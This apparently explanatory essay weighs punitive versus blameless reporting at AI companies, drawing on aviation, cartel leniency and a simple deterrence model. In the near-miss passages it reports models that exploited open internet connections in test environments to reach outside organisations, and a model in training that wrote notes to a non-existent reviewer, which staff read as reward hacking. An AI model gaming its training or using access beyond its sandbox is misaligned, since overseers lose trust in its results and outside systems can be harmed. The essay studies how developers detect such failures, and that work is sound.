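# Punishment or Blameless Reporting: How AI Developers Learn of Their Own Safety Failures

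## What are punitive compliance, blameless reporting and a near miss?

Safety reporting is when people who work with a hazardous technology tell their organisation about mistakes, broken safeguards and events they cannot explain, preferably before anyone is harmed. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have run reporting schemes for decades. Companies that train advanced AI systems need them too, because the first person to see that something has gone wrong is often the engineer who set up a test or the researcher who happened to read a model's output. The problems they see include ordinary human error and alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, or acts in ways they would forbid.

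These companies also discipline staff who break their rules, so a person who reports a failure may be reporting their own breach. Under *punitive compliance*, anyone who breaks a policy receives a set sanction, whatever they intended and whether or not they reported it themselves. Under *blameless reporting*, the organisation does not punish people for what they report, including their own errors, so that it can find and fix the causes. *Just culture* is a middle position, in which the organisation protects people who make honest errors but punishes recklessness and deliberate harm.

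### One open connection

Suppose an engineer at an AI company builds a test environment, meant to be sealed off from the internet, in which a new model will try to break into dummy computers. A month later the engineer finds that the environment had a live internet connection all along. No harm has followed, as far as the engineer can tell, and nobody else has noticed.

If the company practises punitive compliance, its policy might prescribe a written warning for anyone who connects a test environment to the outside. An engineer who reports making such a connection is certain to get the warning, while one who quietly closes it gets the warning only if somebody finds out, and closing it removes most of the evidence. If the engineer keeps quiet, the company learns nothing. It may not learn much from a report either, because the disciplinary process can end once the company knows who broke which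 rule, before anyone asks why the set-up was so easy to get wrong.

Under blameless reporting, the engineer can write to the safety team the same afternoon and keep a clean record. The team then writes a postmortem, a review of how an incident unfolded, what caused it and how to remedy it. The template for new environments may leave the connection open by default, in which case other environments probably have the same fault. Somebody also has to read the logs of what the model did that month, which nobody would have thought to open without the report. A company with a just culture would do all of this and also ask how the connection came to be open. It would still protect an engineer who overlooked a setting, but not one who opened the connection on purpose, knowing what the model could do with it.

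Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a similar real case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Test environments had live internet access, and neither the company's staff nor its testing partner knew. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture".

### What each regime punishes

Few organisations would state punitive compliance in its pure form, but the English judge Lord Denning came close in *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978). He ruled that some activities require so much skill, and have such serious consequences, that a single failure to meet the standard is enough to justify dismissal. The psychologist James Reason cited the ruling in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) and rejected it, because all pilots and control-room operators are fallible and will fall short at some point,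 so by Denning's reasoning they should all lose their jobs.

A milder version is more common. According to *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, an article from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, hospital policies often class every "knowing violation" as reckless. Staff then face discipline even when they broke the rule in good faith, or when many people break it because the system does not work.

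People can still be held responsible under blameless reporting. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a "no blame" or "blameless" culture as one in which organisations investigate failures to improve the system, rather than treating individual blame as the primary remedy. The word "primary" leaves room for some individual blame. Reason thought a complete amnesty neither feasible nor desirable, because a small share of unsafe acts are egregious, such as sabotage or working while drunk, and workers would stop believing in the system if they saw those go unpunished. The alternative is a just culture, which Reason defined as an atmosphere of trust in which people feel encouraged to provide safety information but also know where the line lies between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

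### Why people report, and why they don't

Reason argued that an organisation with no recent accident has little to keep it wary except data about incidents and near misses, and the people who do the work hold most of that data. It therefore needs what Reason called a *reporting culture*, in which staff are willing to report their own mistakes and near misses. Staff may hold back because reporting is extra work, management may do nothing with the report, and most people would rather forget a mistake than write it down. Above all, they do not trust what will happen to them or their colleagues after they report.

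From two aviation schemes that had overcome this, Reason drew five factors:

- protection from disciplinary proceedings, as far as practicable;
- confidentiality, or the removal of names from reports;
- separation between those who collect and analyse reports and those who can impose sanctions;
- rapid and useful feedback to the people who report;
- ease of making the report.

Protection, confidentiality and separation help people trust a reporting system, while feedback and ease of use encourage them to report. A company that promises not to punish anyone may still receive few reports if the form takes an hour and nobody ever replies. Full anonymity might increase trust, but it has drawbacks. Analysts cannot ask the reporter questions, managers can dismiss the report as the work of a troublemaker, and in a small organisation everyone can guess the author anyway, as they could in an AI company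 where four people ran the evaluation. Reason preferred to record names at the start and remove them later.

Laboratories may be a better guide here than aviation. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), Viji Vijayan interviewed fifteen people who work with infectious agents. Fourteen had a reporting system at work, but only two said that their managers encouraged its use. The other twelve reported only serious incidents. Reasons for not reporting included blame, the stigma of seeming clumsy, paperwork, fear of losing the job, and the expectation that a report would only lead to more rules. One participant described a colleague who was retrieving HIV samples without safety goggles when the vials burst and drops got into the colleague's eyes. The colleague hesitated even to tell the supervisor. Vijayan recruited through personal contacts, so the counts are weak evidence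 of how common underreporting is, but the reasons are specific and closely match Reason's list.

### Marx's three categories

The colleague had retrieved samples many times before and, the participant guessed, had begun to wonder what the goggles were for. If so, leaving them off was neither a slip nor an attempt to hurt anyone, and it fits poorly into any scheme that recognises only innocent mistakes and deliberate wrongdoing. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose 2001 paper made just culture a central topic in American health care, uses three categories instead. He explained them in *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

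*Human error* is inadvertent, as when an engineer copies the settings from an old project and misses the line that opens the network. The engineer did not choose to do this, so the threat of punishment cannot deter it. ECRI recommends consoling the person and redesigning the system so that the mistake is harder to make.

*At-risk behaviour* is a choice, typically a shortcut, by someone who no longer sees the risk or wrongly believes it is justified. For example, a team might stop checking that each test environment is sealed because the check takes half an hour and has never found a problem. ECRI recommends coaching and removing whatever made the shortcut attractive.

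*Reckless behaviour* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For example, an engineer might read logs in which a model attacked every machine it could reach, then connect the model to the internet anyway and switch off the monitor to finish before a bonus deadline. Marx accepts a punitive response to reckless behaviour.

The most important distinction is between disregarding a rule and disregarding a risk. Marx pointed out that violating a policy is sometimes the right thing to do. For example, an engineer might see a model start scanning outside machines during a colleague's test run and halt the run without the approval that company policy requires. That engineer has knowingly broken a rule, as has the one with the bonus deadline, and under punitive compliance both should be sanctioned.

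Marx also wanted organisations to judge people's choices regardless of the outcome. Hospitals, in Marx's account, tended towards "no harm, no foul", blaming the last person to touch an injured patient and overlooking reckless acts that happened to injure nobody. Judging by outcome is especially damaging for near misses, which by definition cause no harm. An AI developer that judged this way would say nothing to a reckless engineer who happened to cause no harm, but would blame a careful one whose single slip let a model out.

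The categories are not fixed. Marx conceded that an organisation has to decide for itself what counts as reckless and then stand behind the decision, and that habits it tolerates are less likely to count. Marx estimated that physicians on their rounds met hand-hygiene standards only about half the time, and nobody treated this as reckless. The list of categories has also changed. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) lists four headings from Marx's 2001 paper, including "negligent conduct" and "knowing violations", and notes five behaviours in a 2019 version. Deciding which category an act belongs to takes a further test, such as whether an equally qualified colleague would have done the same.

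At-risk behaviour can also spread until it is how a company works. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, called this the normalisation of deviance: people repeat a practice that breaches safety norms, nothing terrible happens, and they come to see the practice as normal. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same drift, and stress that this can happen without anyone meaning harm. Their historical evidence is three well-documented disasters, which can show how drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster. If they are right, neither punishment nor immunity will be enough to bring such failures to light, because the people involved do not think they have anything to report.

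### Near misses in an AI laboratory

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a later safeguard. Kroll and colleagues explain that safety engineers separate losses from hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss. The unsealed test environment is a hazard from the day the engineer builds it. If a model runs in it and, by luck, attacks nothing outside, that is a near miss. Reporting schemes are generally meant to cover both hazards and near misses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes near misses in AI incident reporting, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a separate criterion for whether official reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks.

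Staff also have to be able to recognise a near miss. Reason cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which workers made more suggestions under a new reporting scheme, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, participants learned how to spot and interpret critical incidents, and the severity of injuries fell by 56 per cent, though accidents were no less frequent. Reason concluded that people need to be very clear about what counts as an incident. In AI development that is far from obvious. The table gives five kinds, with invented examples.

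| Near miss | Example | Whom a report implicates |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test environment | A sealed environment has a live internet connection | The person who set it up, often the one who notices; also the model, if it misused the connection |
| Safety evaluation skipped or run wrongly | A team tests last week's version of a model instead of the one it is about to release | The team that ran the evaluation, and not the model |
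| Monitoring alert nobody read | A monitor flags a test run on Friday night and the flag sits unopened for a week | Whoever was on duty, perhaps the manager who set the rota; also the model, if the alert was correct |
| Training error that rewards the wrong behaviour | A coding exercise gives full marks to programs that fake their test results | The author of the exercise; the model has learned what the exercise taught |
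| Strange transcript dismissed as noise | A model addresses remarks to a supervisor whom nobody has mentioned | At first only the model; later also the person who dismissed it |

AI developers have had several near misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes misconfigured test environments that models made use of, though without compromising any outside system. In February 2026 the company's staff noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. They read the notes, which could easily have passed for a quirk, along with other signs as evidence of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by fooling the training process, and they rolled back three days of training. But in some cases human reviewers dismissed automated monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments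 stayed in use longer than they should have.

Only the strange transcript, when first read, points to a problem with the model alone. A researcher who reports it that day risks little beyond looking fussy. One who ignores it and realizes a month later what it meant must also admit their own lapse. The same goes for the unread alert. Delay turns a report about a model into a report about a person, so under punitive compliance it becomes riskier to make each week.

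It can also be hard to say who or what was at fault. Anthropic's staff at first judged the incidents with the open connections to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September 2026 Anthropic had revised that assessment because it had also found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models' behaviour. Until someone reads the logs, an engineer may also mistake an accident for a near miss because no harm is apparent. Those incidents were not near misses, since the models had broken into real organisations, but the two that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed.

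### Three acts that share a name

People use "reporting" for acts that carry different risks. In a *self-report*, someone reports their own act or omission, as when the engineer admits to leaving the connection open. Someone who self-reports needs *conditional immunity*, a promise not to punish the reported act if certain conditions hold, such as prompt reporting and no intent to harm.

Someone who reports a hazard that nobody caused, such as a model behaving oddly in a properly run test, needs follow-up rather than immunity, since they have broken no rule and accused no one. Barkett and colleagues ask companies to investigate anomalous model behaviour systematically instead of fitting it into an existing risk category.

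Reporting a colleague's or employer's wrongdoing is a form of *whistleblowing*, which is any insider's report of wrongdoing or danger, whether made inside the organisation, to an authority or to the public. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists matters that whistleblowers at AI companies typically report, including pressure to suppress safety concerns and misleading statements to regulators. Whistleblowers need protection from people who have power over them and, if the report is about their employer, someone outside the organisation to report to. The employer's own promise may offer little protection, because internal policies create no legally enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

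A company can protect one of these acts without protecting another. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, whether about misconduct or about the safety of its AI. It defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone spoke up, or meant to discourage people from speaking up. An engineer who reported their own open network connection would be protected from punishment for the report. They would have no such assurance about the connection itself, because the policy has no clause on reporting one's own slip and excludes "performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Showing that the slip was unintentional might not protect them either. OpenAI lists breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct when they are intentional, but its entry for breaches of security policy has no such limit, and an open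 connection could plausibly fall under either. This is not punitive compliance, since no fixed penalty follows and managers have discretion, but the engineer cannot know in advance how they will be treated. The Compliance team also both runs the channel for escalating safety concerns and can lead misconduct investigations, which fits poorly with the separation Reason recommended.

A promise of immunity for one's own errors does little for a person who has seen someone else's. One of the laboratory workers told Vijayan that even when management says it will assign no blame, the person named in a report will feel bad, nobody can be sure that no action will follow, and reporting a senior may have repercussions. This is why Reason wanted protection to extend, as far as possible, to the reporter's colleagues.

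A single event may call for all three acts from the same person. The engineer admits to the wrong setting and hands over a transcript in which the model scanned outside machines. If a manager then asks the engineer to leave the transcript out of the write-up, the engineer should also report the manager, and immunity for the wrong setting does not help with that report.

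## When does the threat of punishment reduce reporting?

The engineer who finds the open connection can report it or close it quietly. A harsher sanction could push that choice either way, because it increases the punishment the engineer risks both by confessing and by being caught after staying silent. Whether it leads to more or less reporting depends mainly on how likely the company is to find out anyway, and on how much of the punishment it still imposes on people who come forward.

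### The engineer's choice

Let *S* be the sanction for someone whose breach the company discovers, measured by how bad it would be for that person. Let *q* be the detection probability, the chance that the company would discover the event if nobody reported it. An engineer who keeps quiet faces an expected sanction of *qS*. If *S* is 100 and *q* is 0.1, the expected sanction is 10.

Let *k* be the share of *S* that the company still imposes on someone who self-reports. It is 1 under punitive compliance and 0 under full immunity. An engineer who reports bears *kS* for certain. Reporting also has a cost *c* apart from any punishment, such as paperwork and embarrassment, and a value *v* to the person who does it, such as a clear conscience or a fault that somebody finally fixes. Altogether, reporting costs *kS* + *c* − *v*. The engineer does better to report if this is less than *qS*, which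 rearranges to

(*q* − *k*)*S* + *v* − *c* > 0.

The sanction affects the left side only through (*q* − *k*)*S*. A harsher sanction therefore increases the left side and makes a self-report more likely if *q* is greater than *k*, and does the opposite if *k* is greater than *q*. The table gives the value of the left side for an engineer whose *v* − *c* is 5, who would mildly prefer to report if there were no punishment.

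| Detection probability *q* | Share still imposed *k* | *S* = 100 | *S* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −85: silence | −175: silence |
| 0.1 | 0 | 15: report | 25: report |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45: report | 85: report |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1: report | −3: silence |

The top row shows punitive compliance for an event that is hard to detect. When *k* is 1, a harsher sanction can never encourage anyone to self-report, because the detection probability cannot exceed 1. With *S* at 100, this engineer would self-report only if the detection probability were above 95 per cent. When *q* is 0.9, by contrast, a company can keep half the sanction and still get the report. An airline raises *q* for its pilots by automatically recording how its aircraft fly.

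In the bottom row, the company gets a report when it forgives 86 per cent of the sanction, but no longer gets one if it doubles the sanction and still forgives 86 per cent. A company that toughens its policy after a scandal could lose reports this way without noticing, because the percentage it forgives has not changed.

On this arithmetic, a company gets more reports by giving immunity to people who report and punishing people who conceal than by abolishing sanctions altogether. An engineer might find the paperwork more of a burden than the fix is worth, so that *v* − *c* is −8. With no sanctions, this engineer stays silent. With full immunity for reporting and a sanction of 100 for concealment, the left side is 10 − 8 = 2, and the engineer reports, partly because silence still carries a risk.

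### Discounts for confession

The core of this inequality comes from the economics of law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines people at random and fines those found to have done something harmful. People can instead confess and pay a smaller, certain fine. They confess if that fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of an examination, which in the notation above means *k* ≤ *q*. The basic model has no *v* or *c*.

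Their main result is that the authority can get confessions without encouraging more harm. If it sets the fine for confessing equal to the expected fine for staying silent, the act carries the same expected fine as before, so the same people commit it. But the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess, and people who dislike risk can exchange an uncertain penalty for a known one.

The right discount therefore depends on how likely the authority was to discover the violation anyway. If the probability of detection was 0.1, a confessor should get 90 per cent off, while 10 per cent is enough if it was 0.9. Kaplow and Shavell gave the example of a suspect who confesses straight after a crime, when the police have little evidence. That suspect should get a much larger reduction than one who waits until the police have gathered a lot. Similarly, the researcher who dismissed a strange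 transcript should get a large discount for confessing on the first day and a small one for confessing after the investigators have opened the logs.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that reductions in punishment for people who confess were often too small in practice, even where the chance of punishment is well below one. They extended the argument to employers, who may treat staff who admit to drug use or pilfering more favourably than staff they catch. The law can also widen the gap between the penalties for silence and confession by punishing concealment separately. Under the US statute on hazardous substances, failing to report a release can bring a fine or prison, separate from any penalty for the release itself. This increases the total penalty for silence but not the penalty for confession, so in the inequality *S* rises and *k* falls.

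Advocates of blameless reporting want to go further than *k* = *q*, but Kaplow and Shavell would stop there, because in their model people weigh the benefit of a harmful act against the smaller of the expected penalties for confession and silence. If confession carries no penalty, people can commit the act, confess and go unpunished, so the threat of punishment no longer deters them. This is a serious objection to immunity for deliberate shortcuts, but a weak one to immunity for slips, which people don't choose to make.

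Even for shortcuts, immunity may sacrifice little deterrence where detection is poor. Suppose a team is tempted to skip the check that a test environment is sealed, the sanction is 100, and the company practises punitive compliance. If the team skips the check and says nothing, its expected penalty is 10 when the probability of detection is 0.1, and 90 when it is 0.9. Immunity therefore removes a deterrent of only 10 in the first case, but 90 in the second. It gives up the least deterrence where the company most depends on reports. How strongly sanctions deter real employees is an empirical question that researchers in computer security have studied.

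The authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model also benefits from confessions for a different reason than an AI developer does. The authority needs to carry out fewer examinations, whereas a developer benefits mostly because it learns of a fault it might otherwise miss and can act before the fault does damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention the benefit of learning about harm early only in a footnote, with the example of a toxic spill that is easier to contain if someone reports it early.

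### What happened when cartel members could confess

Competition authorities use conditional immunity on a large scale. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market, and its members usually hold the best evidence against it. Under the US leniency programme, the first company or individual to self-report can avoid criminal conviction and penalties, according to *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

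The programme began in 1978 but had little success at first. The Department of Justice's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program* explains that companies that confessed before an investigation could escape punishment entirely, but prosecutors kept a great deal of discretion over whether to allow it. The department received about one application a year, and the programme uncovered no international cartels. In 1993 the department made the rules more transparent and gave companies more ways to qualify. Applications then rose nearly twenty-fold.

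Both before and after 1993, the best outcome for a company that confessed was no prosecution and no fine, or *k* = 0. But a company that thought it had only an even chance of that outcome faced an expected *k* of 0.5, which is far too high to encourage confession when the probability of detection is 0.1. The figures come from the department that runs the programme, and it changed several rules at once, so we cannot tell from them how much of the rise was due to certainty alone. An AI company whose managers decide case by case how to treat a confessed mistake, as OpenAI's policy allows, offers its engineers something closer to the 1978 programme than to the 1993 one.

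More leniency applications do not necessarily mean fewer cartels. Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) uses a mathematical model of how cartels form and are discovered to test whether leniency deters them. The model predicts how the number of discoveries should change over time. If leniency makes discovery more likely, discoveries should jump immediately. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels are left to find.

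Miller compared these predictions with every US cartel indictment and similar filing over twenty years. The data covered 342 cartels from 1985 to 2005, according to Jonathan Frisch's master's thesis on the Dutch leniency programme. Discoveries rose significantly just after the 1993 reform and then settled below their earlier level. Miller concluded that this pattern was consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. He adjusted for economic growth and enforcement budgets but had no comparison group unaffected by the reform, so some other change in the early 1990s could have produced part of the pattern.

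A longer data set gives weaker support. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, collected data on 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and had enough information on 247 to analyse what made cartels form and break up. The stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on break-ups, though it had some association with fewer cartels forming. They also put Miller's sample at 222 indictments rather than 342 cartels, perhaps because the two papers counted different things. Like Miller, they could study only cartels that prosecutors had caught.

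In Europe, the effect of leniency seems to have depended on whether immunity was guaranteed. The European Commission introduced leniency in 1996 but did not guarantee full immunity to the first company to confess until 2002. *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2019) reports that a leniency application prompted the investigation in 60 of 89 cartel cases. Frisch describes a study by Steffen Brenner of 61 European cartels, which found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter after 1996 but found no sign that leniency deterred cartels. A later study by Jun Zhou did find deterrence, mainly after the 2002 change. Frisch thinks the guarantee is a likely reason for the difference, though the two studies also used different methods and periods.

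Cartels provide good evidence that a clear and reliable promise of leniency brings in confessions that a vague one does not, but applying this evidence to AI companies takes some care. Cartel members are companies that broke the law on purpose, for profit, and can ask lawyers to work out the odds. They also have partners who may confess first and take the immunity, so leniency raises *q* as well as lowering *k*. Levenstein and Suslow include both changes in their account of a cartel member's choice. An engineer alone with an open connection has no such rival. A company could create rivalry among the four people who ran a faulty evaluation by protecting only the first to report, but colleagues racing to expose each other will not discuss their mistakes freely.

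### How soon the company hears

The reporting rate, the share of events that staff report, matters to an AI developer largely because it determines how long a fault stays hidden. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at an AI company.

Suppose a company has 50 near misses a year, scattered at random, and staff report 4 per cent of them. The company would get two reports a year on average and wait about six months for the first. About one year in seven would pass with no reports. If staff report 40 per cent, the company would get 20 reports a year and wait, on average, under three weeks for the first. Audits and automated monitors would shorten both waits.

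The first report of a particular fault matters more than the first report of any kind. Suppose a template that leaves connections open by default causes five of the 50 near misses each year. At a reporting rate of 4 per cent, the company would wait an average of five years for a report about the template. At 40 per cent, it would wait six months. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, replace their models much more often than every five years, so at the lower rate several generations of models could run in faulty environments before anyone reported the fault.

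Now suppose that immunity raised the reporting rate from 4 to 40 per cent but also made people careless, so that near misses rose from 50 to 60 a year. Before the change, staff reported 2 and left 48 unreported. Afterwards they report 24 and leave 36 unreported. Although there are more near misses, the company is unaware of fewer of them.

The advantage disappears if immunity makes near misses common enough. If 60 per cent of events still go unreported, the total would have to rise by 60 per cent, from 50 to 80, before immunity left 48 events hidden, as many as punishment did. Such an increase is hard to imagine if most near misses are slips, but easier to imagine if most are shortcuts that people took only because they could report them without being punished.

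The total number of near misses also matters, because each might have ended in harm whether or not anyone reported it. A company with 80 is therefore worse off than one with 50, even if 48 stay hidden in both. But reports allow repairs. If ten of the 24 reports in the milder case each led to a repair that prevented one near miss a year, the total would return to 50. If nobody repairs anything, the company has ten extra near misses and gains only a fuller database.

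### Why the number of reports is a poor measure of safety

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the reporting rate, so a company that sees only the reports cannot work out either figure. Twenty reports could come from 50 incidents at a reporting rate of 40 per cent or from 500 at a rate of 4 per cent. If reports fall from 20 to 2, the company may be having a tenth as many incidents, or employees may be reporting fewer of them because a manager sacked someone who did.

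Counts of reports can be misleading. US leniency applications rose nearly twenty-fold after 1993, but nobody concluded that price-fixing had increased that much. The number of cartels discovered is also ambiguous. Frisch cites theoretical work by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang in which a successful policy can either raise or lower that number. It rises if the authorities had been catching few cartels, because better detection uncovers many more, and falls if they had been catching nearly all of them, because the main effect is then that fewer cartels form. The count alone could not show whether the later fall in European discoveries reflected deterrence or better concealment. Borrell and colleagues interpret it as deterrence, and support this with evidence that cartels became shorter-lived.

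An AI developer has an advantage over a competition authority because it owns the logs. It could pick test runs at random, have someone read them closely, and check how many of the near misses in them staff had already reported. If the readers find ten and staff had reported four, the reporting rate is roughly 40 per cent, and the company can use that rate to estimate the total number of near misses. Ten events would give only a rough figure, and the method works only if the runs are chosen independently of what staff reported. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a theoretical study of institutions that report on transactions to a shared detection system, relies on a similar condition, that the chance of the truth coming out must not depend on what an institution reported. An engineer who deletes a log or quietly closes a connection breaks that condition and also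 lowers *q*.

### What the inequality leaves out

People act on their own estimates of *q*, *k* and *S*, which may be far off. Kaplow and Shavell noted that some people stay silent because they underestimate the chance or size of the penalty. In a company that promises immunity, the more likely mistake is to overestimate *k*. Suppose the policy does set *k* at 0, but an engineer who saw a colleague lose a job after owning up believes it is 0.3. With *q* at 0.1, *S* at 100 and *v* − *c* at 5, the left side drops from 15 to −15, and the engineer says nothing. Such silence among staff who saw or heard of others being punished, but were not punished themselves, is called a chilling effect. One dismissal can outweigh a written promise, because staff have seen the dismissal but can't be sure the company will keep the promise. People may also dread punishment more than its probability multiplied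 by its severity would suggest.

The inequality applies only to people who know they have something to report. Kaplow and Shavell gave the example of a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, an engineer who thinks of an open connection as a configuration detail will not consider reporting it, and neither immunity nor punishment changes that.

Reports that lead to nothing reduce *v*, which can fall below *c* if staff learn that nobody reads them. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* makes the same comparison for institutions, which report truthfully if the reward for accuracy exceeds the compliance and leakage costs that truthful reports bring. At *k* = 0, *S* = 100, a detection probability of 0.02 and *v* − *c* = −3, the left side is −1, so the engineer does not report even with complete immunity.

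The value of a report can also depend on what colleagues do. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of Britain's National Health Service in which investigating every report is not worthwhile for the body that receives them. That body cannot credibly dismiss reports of a catastrophe, and it never investigates trivial complaints. For reports of intermediate severity, support from colleagues makes a report look more likely to be genuine. The model is theoretical, but many of an AI laboratory's near misses would fall in that middle range. A researcher with one odd transcript may wait to see whether colleagues are worried, and they may be waiting too.

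Loyalty to a teammate can also keep an engineer from reporting, even with immunity. Suppose the engineer would go unpunished, but the report would expose a teammate who approved the template and would get the full sanction of 100. If the engineer stays silent, the teammate's expected sanction is 10, so reporting adds 90. If the engineer minds the teammate's punishment a fifth as much as their own, those 90 points count as 18 against reporting, and the engineer's net benefit from reporting falls from 15 to −3.

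## What happened when aviation, railways and nuclear plants protected those who reported?

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which normally deletes the names of the pilot and any colleagues involved before the aviation regulator sees the report. Denmark later promised its air traffic controllers similar protection, and four American railways tried it with their train crews. The US nuclear regulator instead forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns, and it steps in when it thinks a plant's staff are afraid to speak.

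### Why American pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the crash investigation showed how little the parties in American aviation shared such information, which led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a reporting programme.

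The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so few pilots would choose to confess to it. It started its reporting programme in April 1975, and by August it had agreed that NASA would collect and analyse the reports. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA's guidance for users, explains that a separate recipient would keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. NASA runs its part as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has no power over anyone's licence, which is the separation Reason recommended, and it employs analysts who know the work, whom it describes as retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots.

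The report form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, keeping no copy unless the report describes an accident or a crime. Analysts also delete anything in the report that could identify the reporter, anyone else it names or, according to a NASA briefing (2021), companies. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

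Reporters get two kinds of protection. The first is that the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The second matters when the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

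- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in any enforcement action during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove, usually with the returned strip, that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

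A pilot with a recent violation on record loses the second protection but keeps the first. If there was no accident or crime, reporting an honest mistake to NASA therefore gives the FAA nothing it can use against the pilot. For most pilots, reporting also gets the sanction waived if somebody else tells the FAA. The waiver is worth more to pilots who expect to be found out, and AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get it. This suits a safety agency well enough, but it skews the reports towards events that somebody else saw.

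Two of the conditions would cause trouble in an AI company. The first is the ten-day deadline, which starts when the person reporting knew or should have known of the problem. An engineer who finds after a month that a test environment had an open connection could still meet the deadline, but a researcher who read a strange transcript and dismissed it might already be too late. The second condition, the exclusion of accidents, is harder to copy. NASA passes reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators with the names still attached, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. A pilot normally knows whether there has been an accident, but an engineer often doesn't know whether a model did any damage until someone reads the logs. Under the same rule, the engineer would have to report before knowing whether the report was protected.

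The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019), a study of the railway scheme that borrowed from ASRS, says the total had passed 1.1 million by 2013. That averages about 30,000 a year.

These totals cannot show whether pilots make more mistakes than they used to. European air traffic authorities had the same problem in 2013, when reported incidents fell by 17 per cent after rising for years. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the official reviewers could not say whether flying had become safer or people had reported less. They wanted countries to speed up automatic monitoring, which records events whether or not anyone reports them.

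### Denmark's fifteen reports

Danish authorities used to prosecute air traffic controllers who let two aircraft come too close together (a loss of separation), and controllers risked a fine or a suspended licence. In a paper for the *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (Hayhurst and Holloway, 2003), Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, which employs Denmark's controllers, described how this affected reporting. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association said on national television that controllers were not reporting losses of separation because they feared punishment and exposure. A parliamentary committee asked the association to explain, and in May 2001 parliament unanimously passed a new law.

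Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the government's own account, lists three changes that came into force together that August. It became illegal for pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports not to report safety events. It also became illegal for officials to disclose a report, and prosecutors could no longer use one against the person who filed it. The combination fits Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, since the law penalised silence separately while removing the penalty for confession.

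Controllers had 72 hours to report, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international group of airlines, regulators and unions. Immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to drugs or alcohol. Nørbjerg also lists gross negligence as an exclusion.

The Danish law also covered events that involve two people. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity by reporting the same event, and so has good reason to report anything a pilot may have noticed. Cartel members face a similar pressure, but the reward goes to the first to confess. In Denmark both people can be protected, so neither has to expose the other to escape punishment.

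SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopaedia, describes how Naviair protects the names of those who report. The supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators tell management who wrote it only if it shows gross negligence, substance abuse or a loss of competence. If a controller has lost competence, Naviair may retrain them, restrict their duties or withdraw their certificate. It does this for safety, not as punishment, but that may not reassure a controller who could lose a certificate.

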